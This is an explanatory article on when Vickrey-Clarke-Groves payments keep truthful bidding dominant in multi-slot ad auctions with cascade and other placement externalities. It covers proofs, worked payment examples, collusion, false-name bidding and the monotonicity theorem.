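# When VCG Payments Keep Truthful Bidding Dominant in Multi-Slot Auctions with Placement Externalities

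## What is a multi-slot auction, and how do placements affect each other?

A multi-slot auction sells several places in an ordered list in a single round of bidding. Search advertising is the familiar example. When a user types "Hawaii" into a search engine, several travel agents want their links on the results page, and the search engine holds an auction to decide which links appear and in what order. Each place in the list is a slot, and an arrangement is an assignment of bidders to slots. Places in a queue have the same structure, with bidders caring about waiting time instead of clicks. Most of the theory was developed for ads, though, because of the money involved. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz report in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that Google's revenue in 2005 was $6.14 billion, and that over 98 percent of it came from auctions of this type.

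Advertisers in these auctions buy clicks. An advertiser's value per click, v, is what one click is worth to it, usually the expected profit from one more visitor to its website. Its click rate is the probability that the user clicks on its ad in a given arrangement. An advertiser with v = 4 and a click rate of 0.5 therefore gains an average of 2 per search, before payment. Edelman and colleagues assume that a click is worth the same to an advertiser whichever slot it comes from, and they cite Nico Brooks, who in 2004 found only moderate differences in purchase rates between positions. This assumption lets one private number, v, represent everything the auctioneer does not know about a bidder. The search engine can estimate click rates from its own records, and the standard theory treats them as common knowledge.

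### The single-slot case

With one slot, the auction is an ordinary sale of one item, and the textbook format is the second-price auction, or Vickrey auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Roughgarden (2016), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, analyses it with quasi-linear utility, meaning that the winner gets the item's value minus the price and a loser gets zero. Bidders with this utility have no budget limit and do not care which rival wins.

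Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins and leaves a gain of 3. Any other bid above 7 wins at the same price, and any bid below 7 forfeits that gain. If the highest rival bid is 12 instead, an honest bid loses and yields zero, but winning would mean paying 12 for something worth 10. In either case the bidder cannot do better than bidding 10. This holds whatever the rivals do and why, because the bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, and the rivals' bids alone set the price.

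An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if truthful reporting is best for each bidder whatever the others report. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, which only requires truthful reporting to be a best reply to the bids rivals actually make. The second-price auction is both DSIC and individually rational, meaning that a truthful bidder never does worse than by staying out, because the winner pays at most its own bid and the losers pay nothing.

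Ads differ in how often users click on them. Suppose a click is worth 4 to ad A's advertiser and 5 to ad B's, but half of the users who see A click on it and only a tenth of those who see B do. Each view is then worth 2 to A's advertiser and 0.5 to B's. The auctioneer can rank the ads by bid times click rate, give A the slot, and charge the lowest bid per click that would have kept A in front. That price is 1, since 1 × 0.5 equals B's score of 0.5. Lahaie (2008), in *An Overview of some Basic Properties of Sponsored Search Auctions*, notes that with a single slot truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy under any such weighting.

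### From one slot to several

With several slots, a bidder's utility is its value per click times its click rate in the chosen arrangement, minus its payment. *Adopting the Cascade Model in Ad Auctions* (Farina and Gatti, 2017) states DSIC for this setting as follows: whatever a bidder's true value and whatever the others report, reporting the true value gives the bidder at least as much utility as reporting any other number. Individual rationality requires that truthful reporting never give negative utility. The paper writes payments as averages per search. The auctioneer divides this payment by the click rate to get a price per click, so an advertiser who owes 0.5 per search and has a click rate of 0.25 pays 2 per click.

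The generalized second-price auction (GSP), in its simplest form, ranks bidders by bid and charges each one the next bid down. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under this rule when there is one slot, but not when there are two or more. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two slots that receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour and three advertisers with values of $10, $4 and $2 per click. If everyone bids truthfully, the first advertiser takes the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. By bidding $3 instead, the same advertiser drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592. The lower slot gets almost as many clicks at half the price. Unlike the loser of a single-slot auction, a bidder who drops a place can still get clicks, and the price has to take account of that for truthful bidding to remain dominant.

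Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge each bidder for the loss that its presence causes the others. To calculate that loss, the auctioneer needs a model of how users click so that it can predict how many clicks each bidder would get in other arrangements.

### Separable click rates

The simplest model calculates an ad's click rate in a slot by multiplying an ad factor, which reflects how attractive the ad is, by a position factor, which reflects how prominent the slot is. Lahaie interprets the position factor as the probability that a user notices an ad in that slot, and the ad factor as the probability that a user who has noticed the ad clicks on it. Suppose two slots have position factors of 1 and 0.5. Ad A, with an ad factor of 0.5, has a click rate of 0.5 in the top slot and 0.25 in the lower one, while ad B, with an ad factor of 0.1, has click rates of 0.1 and 0.05. Theorists call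 such click rates separable. As Cavallo and Wilkens (2014) explain, if the first slot is twice as good as the second for one bidder, it is twice as good for everyone.

Here, A's click rate depends only on its slot, so in the second slot it is 0.25 whatever appears above it. Rivals can affect A's clicks only by outbidding it and pushing it down the list.

Separability also lets the auctioneer maximise welfare, its usual aim, by sorting ads by value per look. Welfare is the sum over bidders of value per click times click rate. A look at A is worth 2 and a look at B is worth 0.5, so A belongs in the slot that gets more looks. Putting A above B gives 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and putting B above A gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Comparing neighbouring ads in this way gives the best order for a list of any length.

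The model does not explain why position factors fall down the page. Theorists assume the decline because it appears in the data. Aggarwal, Feldman and colleagues (2008) criticize this in *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users*. They also raise the more serious objection that it is hard to believe that seeing an ad, and perhaps clicking on it, has no effect on what the user does next.

### The cascade model

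Their alternative starts from a user who reads the ads from the top and decides after each one whether to carry on. The idea has a parallel in research on ordinary search results, where Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four accounts of why position affects clicks. For ad auctions, Aggarwal and colleagues give each ad two parameters. The standalone click rate, p, is the probability that a user who has reached the ad clicks on it. The continuation probability, c, is the probability that a user who has seen the ad goes on to the next one. David Kempe and Mohammad Mahdian proposed a cascade model in the same year, and Farina and Gatti credit them with the version that keeps a position factor as well, to allow for users who trust or notice lower slots less whatever stands above. In that version,

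click rate of an ad = p × position factor of its slot × product of c over all the ads above it.

For the top ad, the product is empty and equals 1. If every ad has c = 1, the product is always 1 and the model reduces to the separable one. If every position factor is 1, as in the case Aggarwal and colleagues study, only the ads reduce readership. No separate assumption is then needed for readership to decline down the page, because each additional ad multiplies it by a number no greater than 1.

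An ad can have a low c because the user found what she wanted, or because the ad annoyed her so much that she gave up on the whole column. In the first case p is probably high and in the second it is probably low, which is a reason to let the two parameters vary freely. It doesn't matter whether the users who click are the same ones who stop, because click rates further down depend only on how many readers remain, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out.

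In the first-click cascade, the user stops at the first click and otherwise reads on, so the continuation probability is c = 1 − p, where p is the click probability. If half of an ad's readers click it, the other half go on to the next ad. This assumption is restrictive, since plenty of people click on several ads before they buy, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

The placement externality is the effect of one bidder's placement on what another receives, and it is the product term in the formula. It can change which order is best. Suppose A and B fill two slots with no position factors and a first-click cascade. A above B gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.25, the same total as in the separable calculation, because A passes on half of its readers and the position factor of the second slot was also 0.5. B above A gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.3, where the separable model gave 1.5. A look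 at B is worth a quarter as much as a look at A, but B drives away so few readers that showing it first gives the higher total. The gain is only 0.05 here, but Aggarwal and colleagues give an example with independent c in which ranking by value per look yields $2.20 and the best arrangement yields $2.50.

### A running example

Now add a third slot and two more ads. There are still no position factors, and users still stop at their first click.

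| Ad | Value per click, v | Standalone click rate, p | Continuation probability, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | x | 1 | 0 |

Ads B and C have the same low click rate and the same high value per click. Every user who reaches ad D clicks on it, perhaps because it belongs to the shop they were looking for. Its value per click is a variable, x. There are four ads and only three slots, so at least one ad can't be shown.

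Consider two orders, each with B on top and D at the bottom.

| Order | Clicks in slot 1 | Clicks in slot 2 | Clicks in slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, D | B: 0.1 | A: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | D: 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 |
| B, C, D | B: 0.1 | C: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | D: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 |

D is in slot 3 in both orders, but its click rate is 0.45 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The difference of 0.36 equals the gap between A's and C's click rates in slot 2. The two match because everyone who reaches slot 3 clicks D, so the three click rates add up to 1 in either order, and any clicks the middle ad gains must come from D.

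A separable model cannot reproduce these figures. It gives D the same ad factor in both rows, so slot 3's position factor would have to be both 0.45 and 0.81. A search engine that estimated a single factor for slot 3 would get a value between the two and be wrong about D in both rows.

The value of slot 3 to D's advertiser depends on which ad is in slot 2. If D's value x is 3, slot 3 is worth 1.35 per search with A in slot 2 and 2.43 with C there, and the advertiser cannot tell which it is getting until the auctioneer has filled slot 2. Total welfare is 2.3 + 0.45x in the order B, A, D and 0.95 + 0.81x in the order B, C, D, so the better choice for slot 2 depends on D's value as well as A's and C's, even though D is in slot 3 either way.

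### Other directions of influence

In a cascade, an ad can affect only the ads below it. B's click rate is 0.1 in both rows of the table, and no ad lower on the page could change it. Other models also let lower ads affect higher ones. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) examines models in which an ad's click rate depends on the entire arrangement. One is the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice in economics in which the user weighs all the ads together. An ad with click rate p when shown alone has odds of p / (1 − p), and its click rate alongside other ads is its own odds divided by 1 plus the sum of all the ads' odds. A has odds of 1 and B has odds of 1/9. Shown together in either order, they have click rates of 9/19 (about 0.47) and 1/19 (about 0.05), both lower than the 0.5 and 0.1 they would have alone.

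Their interest in the general form comes from ads placed inside text written by a language model, such as a sponsor's dog food mentioned in a paragraph of pet-care advice. How well an ad does there depends on the words around it, so the standalone click rate can differ for every pair of ad and slot, and a common position factor no longer makes sense even without rival ads. Fershtman and Pavan (2026), in *Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search*, also challenge the cascade's downward direction in ordinary search. In their model, users read ads in order but can click on them in any order, so an ad's click rate depends on the ads below it as well.

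### Three meanings of "externality"

Writers on these auctions use the word "externality" for three different things, and much confusion about VCG payments comes from running them together.

In the running example, A's presence in slot 2 leaves D with fewer readers and therefore fewer clicks, but each click on D is still worth x. The number of clicks lost depends on p and c, which the auctioneer knows or can estimate, so D's advertiser still has to report only x.

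A rival's ad can also lower the value of the clicks an advertiser still gets. Ghosh and Sayedi (2010), in *Expressive Auctions for Externalities in Online Advertising*, separate competition for attention from competition for sales after the click. An advertiser's value per click is its profit on a sale times the probability that a visitor buys. If the profit on a sale is 40 and one visitor in ten buys, a click is worth 4. If half of those buyers would instead buy from a competitor on the same page, a click is worth 2. No click model captures this loss, because the number of clicks may stay the same. The advertiser's private information then consists of several values, one for each mix of ads it might appear with, which it cannot report in a single bid.

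The third usage refers to the VCG payment. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) describes this payment as the harm that a bidder's presence imposes on the other bidders, and Edelman and colleagues call the same quantity an externality. Their example has slots that receive 200 and 100 clicks an hour and the same three advertisers, with values of $10, $4 and $2 a click. Without the first advertiser, the second would move up to the top slot and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third would get the lower slot, with 100 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser therefore owes $400 + $200 = $600 an hour, or $3 a click.

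Click rates in that example are separable, so no ad drives readers away from any other. The $600 arises only because there are just two slots and someone else wanted them. The VCG harm can thus be large even when the placement externality is zero. In the cascade, a bidder may owe money for the slot it occupies, for the readers it sends away from the ads below, or for both. In the running example, D is at the bottom of the page and takes no clicks from B or the middle ad, which are above it, but it has to pay for occupying a slot that one of the other ads would otherwise fill.

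## Why do VCG payments keep truthful bidding dominant?

Before bidding starts, the auctioneer publishes the allowed arrangements and each ad's click rate in each one. Advertisers then report their values per click, and the auctioneer uses these reports to calculate welfare and chooses the arrangement where it is highest. Each advertiser makes a pivot payment, which equals the others' best possible welfare without that advertiser minus their welfare in the chosen arrangement.

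Balseiro and colleagues define the auction in this general form, where the click rates can be any public function of the ordered arrangement. According to Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, William Vickrey worked out the case of identical goods in 1961, and economists later merged his auction with designs for public goods that Edward Clarke published in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973.

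### The proof

Suppose one bidder has true value v per click, and hold the others' reports fixed, whether honest or not. For any arrangement a, let r(a) be this bidder's click rate and O(a) the others' welfare, calculated from their reports. Let H be the largest value of O(a) over all allowed arrangements. If the auctioneer chooses a, the bidder pays H − O(a).

1. Any report leads to some arrangement a, and the bidder's utility is v × r(a) minus the payment.
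2. Substituting the payment gives v × r(a) + O(a) − H.
3. H depends only on the others' reports, so the bidder cannot change it. The bidder therefore wants the arrangement in which v × r(a) + O(a) is largest.
4. If the bidder reports v, the auctioneer calculates v × r(a) + O(a) for every allowed arrangement and chooses the largest. No other report can lead to anything better.

The payment credits the bidder with the value the others receive, so the bidder and the auctioneer want to maximise the same sum. The auctioneer can maximise that sum only if it knows the bidder's valuation v.

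The proof uses click rates only as numbers that the auctioneer looks up for each arrangement. It doesn't matter whether D's rate is 0.81 because two unobtrusive ads stand above it or because slot 3 has a high position factor, so order effects leave truthful bidding dominant. Once Aggarwal and colleagues had a way to find the best arrangement for their cascade users, truthfulness followed from VCG without a new incentive argument.

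The same holds when ads lower on the page affect those above. With only ads A and B from the running example, two slots and multinomial logit users, the click rates are 9/19 for A and 1/19 for B in either order. Showing both ads gives welfare of 41/19 (about 2.16), compared with 2 for A alone and 0.5 for B alone. A's advertiser pays 0.5 − 5/19 (about 0.237), and B's pays 2 − 36/19 (about 0.105). Since each ad has a slot, these payments come entirely from the clicks that the two ads take from each other.

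### Why subtract H?

Step 3 works for any H that the bidder's own report cannot influence. This gives a family of truthful auctions, named after Groves, that choose the same arrangement and differ only in their payments. The simplest sets H to zero, so the auctioneer pays each bidder the others' welfare. Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that this usually makes no sense because the auctioneer pays out so much. With four bidders, each ad's value counts towards the payments to the other three, so the auctioneer pays out three times the welfare of the page.

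Clarke's choice, the others' best possible welfare, turns the cheques into charges. A bidder whose presence leaves the others' welfare unchanged pays nothing.

Ausubel and Milgrom also report a uniqueness theorem, due to Green and Laffont and to Holmström. Under weak conditions on the possible values, among auctions where bidders report their values directly, only VCG makes truth-telling dominant, always chooses the efficient outcome, and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. An auctioneer who wants all three properties must therefore use VCG prices.

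### The running example

Let D's value per click now be x = 4.5. Users still stop at their first click, and there are still three slots for the four ads.

When two ads stand next to each other in a first-click cascade, welfare is higher with the larger value per click on top. Swapping them changes welfare by the product of their standalone click rates and the difference in their values. So whichever three ads the auctioneer picks, B and C (5 each) go above D (4.5), and D goes above A (4). That leaves four candidates:

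- B, C, D: 0.1 × 5 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 0.5 + 0.45 + 3.645 = 4.595
- B, D, A: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0 = 4.55
- C, D, A: also 4.55, since B and C have the same numbers
- B, C, A: 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.57

The best order is B, C, D. Putting C above B gives the same welfare, but the auctioneer breaks the tie in B's favour. The payments are as follows.

| Ad | Others' best welfare without it | Others' welfare in B, C, D | Expected payment | Click rate | Price per click |
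|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C, D, A: 4.55 | 0.45 + 3.645 = 4.095 | 0.455 | 0.1 | 4.55 |
| C | B, D, A: 4.55 | 0.5 + 3.645 = 4.145 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 4.50 |
| D | B, C, A: 2.57 | 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| A | B, C, D: 4.595 | 4.595 | 0 | 0 | none |

If B were absent, A would appear in slot 3 but add nothing to the others' welfare, because every reader who reaches D clicks and stops there. B's payment therefore comes only from the tenth of all readers who click on B and read no further. Without B, each of them would have had a 10% chance of clicking on C, worth 5, and would otherwise have clicked on D, worth 4.5. B's price per click is the expected value of those lost clicks, 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55. A reader who clicks on C would otherwise have clicked on D, so C's price per click is 4.50.

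D pays only for its slot, where A would have earned 0.81 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.62. D's price per click is by far the lowest of the three, even though in a separable model D would be the ad with the highest click rate and a value close to everyone else's.

### What happens if D's advertiser lies

Hold the other three reports fixed and let D's report vary. The auctioneer's choice changes at three points.

| D's report | Arrangement | D's click rate | D's payment | D's utility when x = 4.5 |
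|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 3.75 | B, A, D | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.755 |
| 3.75 to 5 | B, C, D | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.025 |
| Above 5 | D first | 1 | 2.57 | 1.93 |

Shading the bid to 3, the kind of move that paid off under the generalized second-price auction, cuts the price per click from 2.00 to 0.60. But A then replaces C above D, and D loses almost half its clicks. Overbidding gets D every click at 2.57 each, but the extra 0.19 clicks cost more than they are worth. Bidding 4 or 4.9 does as well as bidding truthfully, but only because of what the others happened to bid. Without knowing their bids, D's advertiser can be sure of landing in the right row only by reporting 4.5.

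The table also shows why the auctioneer cannot change the prices freely. Suppose it charged 1.50 instead of 1.62 for the 0.81 clicks. An advertiser with a value of 3.7 would earn 0.45 × 3.7 − 0.27 = 1.395 by reporting truthfully and 0.81 × 3.7 − 1.50 = 1.497 by reporting 4. If the charge were 1.70, an advertiser with a value of 3.8 would do better by reporting a lower value.

### Payments are never negative and never too high

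The pivot payment is H − O(a), where H is the largest value of O over all allowed arrangements. The chosen arrangement a is one of them, so O(a) cannot exceed H and the payment cannot be negative.

For the upper limit, let a′ be the arrangement that is best for the others, so H = O(a′), and let b be the bidder's report.

1. Since b × r(a′) is at least zero, H is at most b × r(a′) + O(a′), the total reported welfare of a′.
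2. The auctioneer chose a because no arrangement has higher reported welfare, so that total is at most b × r(a) + O(a).
3. Subtracting O(a) from both sides, H − O(a) is at most b × r(a).

The right-hand side is the bidder's reported value for the clicks it gets, so the auction is individually rational. A truthful bidder keeps total welfare minus H, which Levin (2009), in *VCG Mechanisms*, describes as the bidder's marginal contribution to welfare. In the running example, D's advertiser keeps 4.595 − 2.57 = 2.025, and the advertisers of B and C keep 0.045 each because the page would be worth almost as much without either one.

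These are averages per search. The auctioneer can instead charge per click, as *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (2014) describes, so that C's advertiser does not owe 0.405 when the user clicks on something else. C's advertiser then pays 0.405 / 0.09 = 4.50 on 9 percent of searches and nothing on the rest. The average is the same, so the dominance proof still applies. Because the average payment is at most b × r(a), the price per click is at most b, so a truthful advertiser never pays more for a click than the click is worth to it.

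### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the published click rates are correct. The bidder's utility in step 2 uses its ad's real click rate, while the auctioneer in step 4 uses the published one. If the two differ, the bidder and the auctioneer maximise different sums, and truthful bidding may no longer be the bidder's best choice.

The argument assumes that each bidder has a private value per click, v, that multiplies r(a) in every arrangement and does not depend on what other bidders know. This excludes advertisers whose clicks lose value when a competitor is on the page.

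Step 4 requires exact maximisation, because it can fail if the arrangement is only close to the best. The upper limit on payments also depends on exact maximisation.

An auctioneer can restrict the list of allowed arrangements in any way before seeing the bids, and the proof carries over unchanged. Ausubel and Milgrom mention a government that limits how much radio spectrum one owner may hold. But H has to come from the restricted list too, or a truthful bidder can lose money. Suppose the auctioneer decides to show only one ad. A look at D is worth 2.3 and a look at A is worth 2, so D wins. If both terms of the payment use the one-ad list, D's advertiser pays 2 and keeps 0.3. If H comes from the three-slot page instead, the advertiser pays 2.57 and loses 0.27. Truth-telling is still its best report, since underbidding and losing the slot to A would cost it 2.57 − 2 = 0.57, but it would have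 done better to stay out of the auction. The payments therefore violate individual rationality. Farina and Gatti define their payments with a single list for this kind of restricted auction.

A similar problem arises if H comes from a list that is too short. In some click models an ad could bring its neighbours more clicks, say because a well-known brand makes users look at the whole column. If the auctioneer calculated H by deleting that ad from the page, H could be smaller than O(a), and the auctioneer would have to pay the advertiser. Balseiro and colleagues instead calculate H from the arrangement that would be best if the bidder had reported a value of zero. That arrangement may still include the ad, so the payment cannot be negative.

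*Utility must be linear in money.* A bidder who gains clicks worth 1 and pays 1 must be as well off as before, however much it has already spent. A budget violates this condition. If D's advertiser can spend at most 1 per search on average, it cannot afford the 1.62 that a truthful report costs. Reporting 3 instead gets it 0.45 clicks for 0.27, which is now the better choice.

### Collusion and false names

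Dominance means that no bidder can gain by misreporting alone, but bidders may still gain by colluding. In the running example, although A does not appear on the page, its bid of 4 is the only reason D's advertiser pays anything. If A's advertiser bids zero, the arrangement stays the same and D's payment falls from 1.62 to 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. A's advertiser loses nothing, and the two advertisers can split the 1.62 saved.

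This can happen without advertisers talking to each other, because many of them leave their bidding to the same agency. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2018), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, cite a 2011 survey of 74 large US advertisers in which about 77 percent had fully outsourced their search marketing. One agency, Merkle, ran the 2016 campaigns of two charities, Habitat for Humanity and the Salvation Army, that were bidding against each other on hundreds of keywords. Such an agency can lower one client's bid to reduce what another client pays.

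In auctions where bidders want packages of items, bidders who would lose with honest bids can sometimes win by colluding. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a sale of two spectrum licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, and two others value one licence each at $0.5 billion. Honest bids give both licences to the first bidder. But if the two small bidders each offer $2 billion, they win, and each pays zero because the total value of the others' winning bids is $2 billion whether or not that bidder takes part. This works because the first bidder sees the licences as complements. If it had offered $1 billion for each licence separately, the small bidders would each have had to pay $1 billion for a licence they value at $0.5 billion.

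A single bidder can do the same thing by entering under two names. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, give an example with two identical items. One bidder values the pair at 1.0 and a rival values it at 0.8, and neither wants a single item. If the first bidder bids truthfully, it wins and pays 0.8. If it poses as two bidders who each bid 0.5 for one item, each pays only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because VCG credits it with the other's reported value of 0.5. The total payment falls to 0.6.

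The attack can also backfire, so it is a gamble for a bidder who does not know what the rivals want. If the rival wants only one item, at 0.4, the honest bidder pays 0.4 for the pair, while the two false bidders pay 0.4 each. Gafni and colleagues show that with two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium whenever the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least two thirds, whatever the distribution of values. With three or more bidders, no such guarantee holds for every distribution.

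Zeng (2025) proves in *Identity-Compatible Auctions* that, among efficient single-item auctions with the highest revenue, the second-price auction is the only one in which a buyer never gains by bidding under extra names, whatever the rivals' values.

On a page of ads, an advertiser has a different reason to enter twice, because a second ad can win a second slot. Ads B and C have identical numbers, so suppose they belong to one advertiser registered under two names. It pays 0.455 + 0.405 = 0.86 for clicks worth 0.95, a gain of 0.09. With B alone, the page would be B, D, A, and the advertiser would pay 4.5 − 4.05 = 0.45 for clicks worth 0.5, a gain of 0.05. Reporting 5 is the best it can do with one ad, but it gains more by entering two.

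## What must a rule satisfy if it does not pick the best arrangement?

The proof for VCG payments assumes that the auctioneer finds the best arrangement exactly. With many ads and slots that can take too long, and an auctioneer that wants revenue may prefer another arrangement. It may therefore use a different rule, meaning any procedure fixed before the bidding that turns bids into an arrangement or a lottery over arrangements. When each bidder's private information is a single number, one condition determines which of these rules have payments that make truthful bidding dominant.

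### The monotonicity theorem

Let r(b) be a bidder's expected clicks when it bids b and the other bids are fixed. A rule is monotone if r(b) never falls as b rises, for any bidder and any rival bids. Truthful payments exist exactly when the rule is monotone. Roger Myerson proved this for the sale of one item in 1981, and *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (Archer and Tardos, 2001) extended it to other problems with one private number per participant. The paper's main example is a set of machines that process jobs at a private cost per unit of work, so the condition is reversed, and a machine must never get more work by reporting a higher cost.

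To see why monotonicity is necessary, take two possible values y < z, and let T(b) be the expected payment of a bidder who bids b.

1. A bidder with value y must not gain by bidding z, so T(z) − T(y) is at least y × (r(z) − r(y)).
2. A bidder with value z must not gain by bidding y, so T(z) − T(y) is at most z × (r(z) − r(y)).
3. Both can hold only if y × (r(z) − r(y)) is no larger than z × (r(z) − r(y)). Since z is larger than y, r(z) − r(y) cannot be negative.

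If the higher bid brought fewer clicks, the auctioneer would have to offer a discount to keep the high-value bidder from bidding lower. But the low-value bidder loses less from getting fewer clicks, so the same discount would lead it to make the higher bid too.

The two inequalities also determine the payments. Suppose clicks jump at a bid of t, and choose y just below t and z just above it. The extra payment lies between y and z times the jump, so it must equal t times the jump. Where the click curve is flat, both limits are zero and the payment cannot change. A bidder therefore pays, for each additional batch of clicks, the lowest bid that would have brought that batch. Adding up the batches gives

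T(b) = b × r(b) − (area under the click curve from 0 to b).

As in the Groves family, the auctioneer may add to a bidder's payment any amount that the bidder's own bid does not affect. If the auctioneer adds nothing, a bidder without clicks pays nothing and no payment is negative.

Conversely, these payments make truthful bidding dominant for every monotone rule. A truthful bidder with value v gets a surplus equal to the area under its click curve up to v, which is never negative. If it bids more than v, any extra batches it buys are priced above v, and if it bids less, any batches it gives up are priced below v. The same reasoning applies to the second-price auction, which has only one batch.

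Archer and Tardos proved parts of the theorem with pictures and used calculus to derive the payment formula for smooth curves. Click curves in ad auctions are usually staircases, and Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, point out that the calculus fails even for a curve with one step. They give an elementary proof that covers staircases. If two payment rules are both truthful, steps 1 and 2 confine the change in each payment from y to z to the same interval, so the two changes differ by at most (z − y) × (r(z) − r(y)). That bound is zero where the curve is flat and shrinks to zero as y and z approach a jump, so the two payment rules can differ only by a constant.

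### Clicks, not rank

The running example passes the test, since D's click rate rises from 0 to 0.45, 0.81 and 1 at bids of 0.6, 3.75 and 5. The area under the click-rate curve up to a bid of 4.5 is 3.15 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 2.025. The payment at that bid is therefore 4.5 × 0.81 − 2.025 = 1.62, the same as the VCG payment. Equivalently, D's advertiser pays 0.60 per click for the first 0.45 clicks and 3.75 per click for the next 0.36, a total of 0.27 + 1.35 = 1.62.

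When D's bid reaches 3.75, D gains clicks while staying in slot 3, because C replaces A above it. An auctioneer that set prices by slot would charge D 0.27 both below and above that bid. An advertiser with a value of 1 would then keep 0.54 by bidding 4, but only 0.18 by bidding truthfully.

An ad can also get fewer clicks in a higher slot. D gets 0.81 clicks in slot 3 below B and C, but only 0.5 in slot 2 below A. If D raised its bid and a rule moved it from the first arrangement to the second, the rule would fail the test because D would lose clicks, even though it moved up a slot. With separable click rates, moving up never reduces an ad's clicks.

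### Exact maximisation over a fixed set

For a large family of rules, monotonicity follows from two inequalities, so there is no need for the impractical task of checking a rule bid by bid. These are the rules with a restricted list, for which VCG payments already work: the auctioneer fixes a list of arrangements before seeing any bids and always picks the one on the list with the highest welfare. Suppose the rule picks a when the bidder bids y and a′ when the bidder bids z, with y below z. As before, O is the others' welfare.

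1. At y, a was at least as good as a′: y × r(a) + O(a) ≥ y × r(a′) + O(a′).
2. At z, a′ was at least as good as a: z × r(a′) + O(a′) ≥ z × r(a) + O(a).
3. Adding the two and cancelling the O terms leaves (z − y) × (r(a′) − r(a)) ≥ 0, so the higher bid brings at least as many clicks.

Balseiro and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction for click rates that depend on the whole ordered page. Their proof does not limit how much the arrangement can change between the two bids.

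As D's bid x varies, the welfare of each arrangement is a straight line whose slope is D's click rate. The lines are 2.57 for B, C, A, then 2.3 + 0.45x, 0.95 + 0.81x, and x with D on top. The auctioneer always chooses the highest line, and the highest of several lines can only get steeper as x grows. Jiang, Gao and Cai (2026) use this in *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* to show that the pivot payment and the area formula agree. The area under D's click rate, from a bid of zero to D's actual bid, equals the increase in welfare, which is 4.595 − 2.57 = 2.025.

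Rules of this kind are called maximal in their range. One example is a rule that picks the best page among those with two ads. At x = 4.5 it shows B above D, for a welfare of 4.55 instead of 4.595. D's click rate rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.9, then 1, at the same bids as before, so at x = 4.5 its advertiser pays 0.6 × 0.5 + 3.75 × 0.4 = 1.80. The pivot payment calculated over two-ad pages is the same, 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.80.

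The set may also contain lotteries over arrangements. The proof then applies to expected clicks, and the auction is truthful in expectation, meaning that truthful bidding is best on average over the auction's own randomness. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) credits Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen with the converse for rules without lotteries, which is that VCG payments are truthful only for rules that are maximal in their range, possibly with weights on the bidders. A monotone rule outside this family needs payments computed with the area formula.

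The proof fails if the set of allowed pages depends on the bids. Suppose the auctioneer allows only pages that list ads in decreasing order of bid times standalone click rate, which would be the best order if click rates were separable. A scores 2 and D scores x.

- If D's advertiser bids 1.9, A may stand above D. That page is worth 2 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 2.95, and D gets 0.5 clicks.
- If it bids 2.2, D must come first, every reader clicks on it, and the page is worth 2.2. The page A, B, C is worth 2.475, so D disappears.

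The auctioneer maximised correctly both times, but the page with A above D was no longer on the list at 2.2, so step 2 compares the winner with an arrangement that the auctioneer could not have chosen there. *Which Mechanism for Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities?* (Gatti and Rocco, 2013) imposes the same ordering on every ad except the last in a fast auction for cascade users. Its monotonicity proof assumes that the arrangements chosen at two different bids are available at both, which the ordering requirement does not guarantee.

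The auctioneer must also maximise the welfare the page actually delivers. Jiang and colleagues give an instance in which exactly maximising a simplified substitute for that welfare breaks monotonicity.

### Which changes are safe?

An auctioneer can depart from plain welfare in several ways without losing monotonicity.

The auctioneer may multiply each bidder's value by a positive weight and add a bonus to each arrangement, if it fixes both in advance. A rule that exactly maximises the resulting total is called an affine maximiser. The two inequalities still hold, with the bidder's weight as a common factor. Each bidder pays the pivot payment, calculated from the others' weighted welfare plus the bonus, divided by the bidder's own weight.

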